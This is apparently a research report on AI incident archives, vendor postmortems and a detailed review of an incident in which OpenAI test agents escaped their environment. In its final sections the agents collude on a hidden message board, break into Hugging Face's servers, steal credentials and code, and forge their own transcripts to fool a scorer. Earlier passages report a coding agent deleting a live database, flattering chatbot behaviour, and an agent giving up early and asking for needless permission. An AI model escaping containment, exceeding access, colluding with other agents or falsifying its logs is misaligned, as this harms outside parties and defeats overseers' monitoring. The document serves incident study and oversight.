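Without the last field, a count of "incidents" would give the two equal weight. Of the 487 records, 184 (38 per cent) involved real harm, but this percentage depends mostly on how the events became public. Among attacks seen in use and failures with no attacker, 179 of 202 records involved harm, compared with only 5 of 285 among weaknesses that researchers or companies disclosed or demonstrated. If security researchers published twice as many weaknesses next year, the percentage would fall even if agents caused the same amount of damage.

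Some of the most useful fields are mostly or entirely empty. The sources don't describe how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent a database password would want to know what access the agents in these incidents had.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they label it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check cannot show whether two people working independently would choose the same labels.

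### What the archives miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter an archive. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and get the record to a person who will report it. The archive then has to find the report and accept it. The losses compound, so if each of the six filters let through 80 per cent of the incidents that reached it (an invented figure), only about 26 per cent of incidents would enter the archive.

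Some kinds of incident reach public archives much more easily than others. An American chatbot that gives a shocking answer will probably make the news, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never do so, because each applicant sees only a refusal.

Editors can fill some of the gaps in an archive by searching for missed incidents, but doing so changes the archive's counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reviews the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 and describes searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases the archive had missed. The largest category was scams and consumer fraud using AI-made media, with 22 incidents. At least nine of them came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, which are in the region he searched.

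Seven of those nine describe scams from 2023 or 2024. A count of 2024 incidents made at the start of 2026 would therefore have been lower than one made that May. Counts for recent years will usually be incomplete for the same reason, so an apparent fall in the latest year may just mean that editors have not yet added all of its incidents.

An archive that relies on stories about AI could easily overlook a large event that the press covers as something else. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok note in *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble* that the AI incident archive was missing the fall in Japanese and American share prices on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading. The press covered the fall as a story about markets. Whether it belongs in the archive is debatable, since many trading programs follow fixed rules.

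### Separating harm from use

Even a complete count of incidents would need to be compared with exposure. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for doing this. The analyst first asks how many harmful events occurred among particular people or systems, in a particular situation and over a particular period, then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods.

Direct measurements are best. If none exist, the analyst combines partial sources, and if that is impossible, asks experts for a plausible range. When the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Otherwise, the result goes into one of four groups:

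- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and use is growing or steady.
- **Mitigating:** use is growing, but harm per use is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** use is falling, but harm per use is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and use is falling or steady.

The paper's main example is an estimate of how often chatbots responded badly to Americans who were talking about suicide or self-harm. The paper estimates that about 34 million Americans used chatbots weekly in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the paper applies that share to every chatbot.

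They also used OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave an undesired response. The rate was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. Adding up the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
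| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved, which makes the trend "mitigating". The AIID's few matching entries are only a minimum count and could not have shown this trend.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the result was "mitigating" in 59 per cent of simulations, "escalating" in 10 per cent and unclear in the rest. These percentages account only for errors of those kinds and sizes.

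The heavy reliance on OpenAI's data is a larger concern. The company measured its own models on "challenging" conversations, so the rate of bad responses in ordinary ones may have been much lower than 60 per cent. Other companies' chatbots, including the character-playing ones popular with teenagers, may have improved less. The direction of the trend is plausible, but the totals could be far off.

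The framework gave no answer for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't report their attempts and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Governments can still learn from this gap which data they would need to collect.

### What companies tell their investors

Researchers could also use archives to check whether companies report their failures elsewhere. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) were able to match 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 with 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet had 86 of these incidents and Meta had 81, together more than half.

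They then searched the annual, quarterly and major-event reports that each company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 12 months after the incident.

| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
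| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents appeared in a form that an investor could trace. The general language was often only loosely relevant, covering both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases and only one of the two in the rest.

Most of the disclosed incidents clearly affected the company's finances or led to formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Severe incidents were disclosed slightly more often than minor ones (2 of 42, against 4 of 215), but with so few disclosures the difference could easily be due to chance.

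None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about matters a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a wrongful arrest can seriously harm someone without affecting Alphabet's profits. The companies may also have discussed some incidents in press releases or calls with investors, which the study did not search.

The search seems to have been thorough. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no mention that the search had missed. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could still be about 7 per cent, but even then roughly nine in ten incidents would be absent from the filings.

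### Evidence that the archives prevent repeats

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has tools for looking up past failures before building a system. Its "risk checklist" feature finds incidents by a system's goals, methods and possible failures. In August 2026, the AIID also published a case study on matching past incidents to organisations' uses of AI. But there is little public evidence that anyone has found a record, changed a system because of it and avoided a repeat of the failure.

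Other uses are easier to document. Teachers have used the AIID in class, The Guardian drew on Atherton's analysis of deepfake fraud, and Time and the *World Disasters Report* have used MIT's tracker. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 80 per cent said they would apply the new framework. That shows interest, but fewer may actually use it, because applying the framework takes much more effort than saying it would be useful.

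Kumar and colleagues come closest to prevention by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would therefore never test for a failure like Replit's. Kumar and colleagues also say they are using the registry to write test scenarios, but they don't report that this has prevented any failures.

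Archives can also show what people did after a failure. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893. They had to add four categories to MIT's list of remedies, including legal enforcement, restrictions on the product, and "avoidance and denial". Developers can find ideas for remedies in these articles, but a company's announcement that it has restricted a feature is weak evidence that the problem stopped.

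Failures similar to the Replit case of July 2025 keep appearing with agents made by other companies. Among the incidents Atherton reviewed in spring 2026, a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted an online course provider's database and its backups. A Cursor agent reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment.

These reports don't show whether the users had heard of the Replit incident, or whether a search would have changed what they did. Archives built on news also miss almost all successful prevention, because when a developer reads about Replit and withholds the database password, there is no accident for the press to cover. The people who run the archives could learn more by asking those who search before a launch what they were looking for and what they changed afterwards.

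## Vendors' reviews of their own product faults

When a chatbot fails, the editors of a public archive often have to leave the cause blank because only the company has the records that show it. Sometimes the company publishes an explanation. OpenAI did so in May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic did so that September, after faults in its servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Both reviews contain details that no outsider could have found, but each company decided what to investigate, what to publish and when.

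### What a vendor can see

Besides the question and answer that a user sees, the vendor can look up which model version wrote the answer, which settings came with the request, which server handled it, and what engineers had changed that week. On a web forum, an Anthropic engineer who posts as bcherny looked into a complaint that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had invented facts. The user had supplied the reference numbers of five feedback reports, so the engineer could read the transcripts. The engineer confirmed from the logs that every request had specified a high level of reasoning, but found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up.

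A vendor can also trace a habit to the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun mentioning goblins so often. Staff sorted ChatGPT's answers by the "personality" each user had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5 per cent of the answers but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. An outsider could have counted these mentions, but could not have examined the scores used in training. Staff found that the scoring system meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to prefer answers with goblins or gremlins in them.

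Privacy rules keep some of the evidence from the vendor's engineers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes internal controls on how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. An engineer may therefore know that a request went to the wrong server without being able to read the answer. Anthropic can still study use in bulk, as it did in a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but such a summary is unlikely to reveal a subtle mistake in a single session. Users often know more about whether the answer was right because they have tried to run the code.

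Vendors also hold evidence that they don't look at. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2025 the company's investigators searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

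### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

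The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

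OpenAI's response was quick:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI releases the update to all users.
- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving. Late that night they change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation.
- **28 April:** OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **2 May:** It publishes its full review.

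The automated tests had missed the problem because none of those required before launch measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it, but one measure in such tests is the same thumbs-up button that had helped to train the model, so flattery could improve the test result as well as the training score.

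Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers gave more weight to its good numbers and launched it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem there and nobody entered it in the formal results. In that case, the review left out its most useful fact: staff had identified the problem by name, but the launch process had no step for taking it into account.

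The remedy was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" responses. This version was the late-March update, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the late-March update's gains in maths, science and coding.

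OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, offer some users early trials, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This last promise matters most, because it would let testers' judgement influence whether a launch goes ahead.

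OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Comparing it with the second post shows how much a company can leave out while appearing to explain a fault. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the earlier post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as similar to a good review of a service outage.

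### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of computer chip and sells access directly and through Amazon and Google. In August 2025, three separate faults began to worsen some of Claude's answers.

| Fault | What happened | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
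| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Word selection | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | From 25 or 26 August; changes reversed on 4 and 12 September | Not published |

The routing fault got worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers. Users' follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as their earlier ones, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others had no trouble.

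Anthropic first said in a notice, copied by Willison (2025) on 9 September, that the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, it disclosed in its review that about 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true, because if 0.8 per cent of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one going wrong. But a customer deciding whether to recheck a month's work needs to know the share of users affected, which the notice did not give.

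The word-selection fault resembles the Patriot's clock error, and in both cases a partial correction made things worse. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and picking one of the most likely. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different words as most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the top word. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut occasionally gave completely wrong results.

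Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's tests did not show the decline. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores the final result may miss the mistake. Averages can also hide a fault. For example, if a model answered 80 per cent of test questions correctly on a good server and 60 per cent on a bad one, sending 0.8 per cent of questions to the bad server would lower the average by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point.

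The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Comparing daily complaint counts with the list of changes might have revealed the connection, but Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to do this.

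The vendor promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. Live testing addresses the routing fault most directly, since a test on a separate machine would bypass the faulty routing.

### Whether the remedies held

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) again traced users' complaints of declining quality to three overlapping changes. On 4 March the company had lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's break, but a bug then caused the software to delete it on every turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to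 keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

The servers and the software that runs the model on them were unaffected, and Anthropic wrote that it could confirm this immediately. The 2025 remedies may therefore have worked for the part of the system they covered. The new faults were in the product built on top. Engineers again struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation, and again neither their tests nor their own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Many staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an internal experiment hid the deletion bug from them. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of tests, but it lowered scores by 3 per cent on one test in a broader set run after the complaints.

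Some users had better evidence this time, because Claude Code leaves records of its sessions on their own computers. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. That fits Anthropic's dates, but Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the first of the three changes. bcherny replied publicly that a change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen had not affected the reasoning itself, a claim outsiders could not check. The review's three causes also don't include the lack of reasoning he found in the five transcripts.

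Anthropic's new promises included having more staff use the public version, running a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and releasing risky changes gradually. These measures would have helped with the April faults, but whether they help with future faults depends on where those occur.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. Outside psychiatrists found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, handled mental health problems better than GPT-4o, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the goblins again came from a reward signal with an unintended effect, and a sycophancy test would not have caught them. OpenAI measured the habit in November 2025 and did not find it alarming. By the time staff found the cause, they had already started training the next model, GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Goblins are harmless, but a harmful habit could spread from one model to the next in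 the same way.

OpenAI had also investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported on 31 October that the Codex team had found smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour but no single large cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes finding a fault that had shipped on 1 October and that the investigation had missed. He reported the fault and its cause on 8 January 2026. He writes that it gave no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version and only on some computers. He could find it because OpenAI publishes the code of the program that runs on users' machines. Outsiders could not have found a fault in the model or its servers this way.

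### 150 incidents in systems with several parts

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning lay in how several pieces of software worked together, and the tests on each piece did not catch it. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents in systems of this kind, which combine a language model with other components, such as a document search or a tool that sends emails. They took 97 from the public reviews and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports dating from 2024 and 2025.

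Two researchers independently noted where each failure started, how it spread, how long it took to detect and what caused it. They then merged their notes into 23 types of failure in five categories.

| Where the failure started | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model) | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation (writing the answer) | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration (deciding which component runs next) | 28 | 18.7% |
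| Integration (passing data between components) | 24 | 16.0% |

In about half of the incidents, the system seemed to be running normally while its output was wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one, a scheduled job changed the program that converted documents into numbers for searching, but not the one that converted users' questions. The search then returned largely irrelevant documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

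Paul and Nandy propose checks between components, including an alarm for when the average match between question and documents falls below 0.62. In that incident the average had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so the alarm would probably have caught the problem on the first day. In experiments, checks on retrieval and output caught 73 per cent of silent failures, but the researchers used only one test system and put in faults from their own list.

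The percentages don't show how common each failure is outside the sample. The company reports come from a few organisations, and most of the open-source ones concern two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The sample also excludes failures that nobody noticed or could explain, because every incident had to have a documented cause. If those failures tend to be silent, the true delay is longer than 4.2 days. The coders' agreement was high (kappa 0.84), but Paul and Nandy measured it after two rounds of reconciling differences, so it doesn't show that two people working independently would sort the reports the same way.

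At least one of the recorded causes looks wrong. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality check. Both languages normally store these two values as the same 64-bit number, so the failure probably had another cause.

### Reviews without blame or outside checks

Engineers usually try to keep such reviews "blameless", explaining why a decision seemed sensible at the time without naming whoever made it. An engineer who expects punishment is unlikely to volunteer that she removed the workaround. The Army leaves units' names out of its publications for much the same reason.

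This approach works well for technical causes but less well for management decisions. Anthropic admitted relying too heavily on noisy tests and published an example that reproduces the word-selection fault, which could help other companies that use the same chips. OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of "positive signals" from the users who had tried it. That explanation doesn't identify who could have stopped the launch or which signals counted most. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to return daily to the flattering version, which a review can include without naming anyone. This information would have been relevant in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

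The vendor also decides what its review covers. OpenAI reviewed one update, although the flattery had started earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They could not show how many of these crises the flattery caused. OpenAI's review came out four days after the rollback began, so it could hardly have covered harm that took months to surface, but a later review could have.

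Publishing a review late can also do harm. Anthropic's 2026 review appeared 50 days after the first of the three changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed a signal during the trouble more than a detailed explanation afterwards. A message inside the product had announced the lower reasoning level, so "silence" is a little unfair, but nobody told users about the deletion bug while it was spoiling their work. Some had cancelled their subscriptions by the time the review appeared, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who appreciated it but doubted that Anthropic had found every fault. A carmaker with a comparable defect would have had to file dates and causes with NHTSA.

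Early notices can be very brief. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, at first listed three affected services and gave no cause. That is reasonable in the first few minutes, and users at least learn that the fault may not be in their own code.

Without an outside check, a vendor's denial may not convince anyone, even if it is accurate. In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and one published parts of his logs. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes an Anthropic spokesman who denied any intent and blamed mistakes and excessive caution. Some users had asked Claude to explain its behaviour, but Drew Breunig, a software founder, pointed out that its answers prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologises after a bad session, even when it was right. Users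 can see what Claude did from their logs, but only Anthropic can show how it trained the model, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

A vendor can give outsiders enough access to test its account. OpenAI did this when it had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its findings on how its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

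## The review of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents taking the test left the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its source code.

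The incident was a failure in testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of it. It belongs with failures in live use because it harmed an outside company that had no part in the test. The OECD's definition of an incident also covers harm from developing an AI system. The review was unusual because OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, which vendors normally keep private.

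### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
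| 5 July | After an internal software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew of, and resumed security tests on 7 July |

The US Army can declare a trend after three validated observations. OpenAI had three in about six weeks, but nobody seems to have connected them. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it was important.

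The repairs in early July made sense for a software flaw, and OpenAI also told the supplier about the vulnerability. But the repairs didn't address the agents' habit of looking for ways out, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue. OpenAI now attributes it to misalignment, meaning that the models solved hard tasks by methods their developers did not want. As at Minab, how the incident is classified affects who has to act, because a security team can patch software, but changing how a model behaves is usually the job of the people who train it.

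OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post on the same day it wrote "should" instead of "could". "Should" is the better word for the June alert, since responders had already traced that alert to the agents.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

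On 19 July an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems led staff to start shutting down the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, so the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

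The alert that led to the discovery concerned separate activity by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that activity, the company could have taken much longer to make the connection.

### What the two reports covered

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, which was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says CrowdStrike checked "key findings" but does not list them. OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Both reports came out on 26 August.

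| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Company staff and paid advisers | Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the records from 7 July or later |
| Main subject | How the attack happened, its causes in training, and the remedies | What the agents did, how they worked together, and the reasons they gave |
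| Not covered | A full account of staff decisions, which OpenAI is still reviewing | How training produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its remedies |

The outside team's review did not cover May, when agents began using the message board, or 19 July, when their activity led to the discovery. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of both.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is on sale.

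Many had tasks without a valid solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs cannot be broken into by the route the task requires. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The 22 per cent is lower than the makers' estimate would suggest. Their estimate may be too high, or models may sometimes have reached a correct answer by a forbidden route.

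Investigators disagree about why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, and Hugging Face's own investigators said the same, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents' messages and reasoning suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built that check.

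The second explanation has better evidence. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but not the messages they had exchanged beforehand. If the second explanation is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

### Six days on site

The outside team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

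The extra visits gave the team much better evidence. On the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The team could learn little from that sample about agents that found the message board but did not join in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which the team already had. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a project, usually meant an agent that had organised much of the work.

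To estimate how much was still missing, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90 per cent of agents' activity on the board. But they depended on OpenAI for the data and could not search its systems themselves.

OpenAI also set the dates and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It added one of the seven questions, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The private version of the report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

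The published report opens with a statement that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers the team's judgement of the cuts without revealing what OpenAI removed, though it cannot cover records that OpenAI never supplied. Other investigators could include a similar statement in their reports.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Their wish to be invited again was a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. The NTSB, which investigated the Waymo car in Austin, can open an investigation without a company's invitation.

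### An AI model as the reader

A transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Even if each transcript were only that long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material and pick out passages for them to check. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it hard to follow. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the analysis that they had missed for some time, and they expect others remain. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' behaviour look more reasonable or better organised than it was.

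About one in twenty of the agents ran on the same model that summarised the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another company's model would have avoided this overlap, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with a competitor's system. Otherwise, a second team could check the work by reading a random sample of transcripts in full, without seeing the model's summaries.

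The risk varies between findings. A program counted the messages in a stored copy of the board, and the team could check that program. Claims about what most agents were trying to achieve depend much more on the model's interpretation.

### Logs that the agents had changed

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, were also partly false, with entries in which the agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They searched for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out because a good forgery would be hard to detect.

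At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their records. In the cases the team examined, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. This is mildly reassuring about their aims, but a false entry would also mislead a human investigator.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the outside team received. In that case, comparing the logs with the transcripts would be a good way to find further false entries. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to the claim.

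The team had another record to check against, because they could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. Hugging Face's records were also useful. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and its list of stolen credentials helped to link the two cases. An agent that rewrites its own transcript does not change such outside records, unless it has also broken into the systems that hold them. The agents had gained substantial control over some of Hugging Face's servers, so even its records may not be completely safe from tampering.

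The practical lesson for a hospital or army unit that uses agents is to keep at least one log that the agents cannot write to. An agent that can write to a log may alter it without leaving a visible gap. Most of the other failures in this report involved missing or incomplete records, where an investigator can at least see that something is missing.

### A framework from 2025

A year before the attack, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a method for investigating such cases. The method sorts causes into three classes, and one incident can have causes in all three.

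| Class | What it includes | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised contact between agents |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | Impossible tasks, a shared software service, and messages from other agents |
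| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Agents assumed that the scorer would check their methods, and joined the attack although their own reasoning described it as out of scope |

"Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind. The classes are useful because they have different remedies. OpenAI can change the training, the makers of ExploitGym can remove impossible tasks, and whoever runs a test can separate the agents properly.

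Ezell and colleagues also list the data that developers should keep for investigators:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and its supporting software, including its written reasoning, with times.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version and settings, a history of changes, and a secure way to run the system again.
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent did with it, and any errors.

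OpenAI did fairly well on the logs. The outside team received the agents' raw reasoning, which almost no public archive includes. However, most transcripts were missing some activity, and none recorded when each action happened, so the team had to work out the times. On tools, OpenAI had saved the contents of the compromised software service before rebuilding it, and it worked with the supplier to reproduce the flaws.

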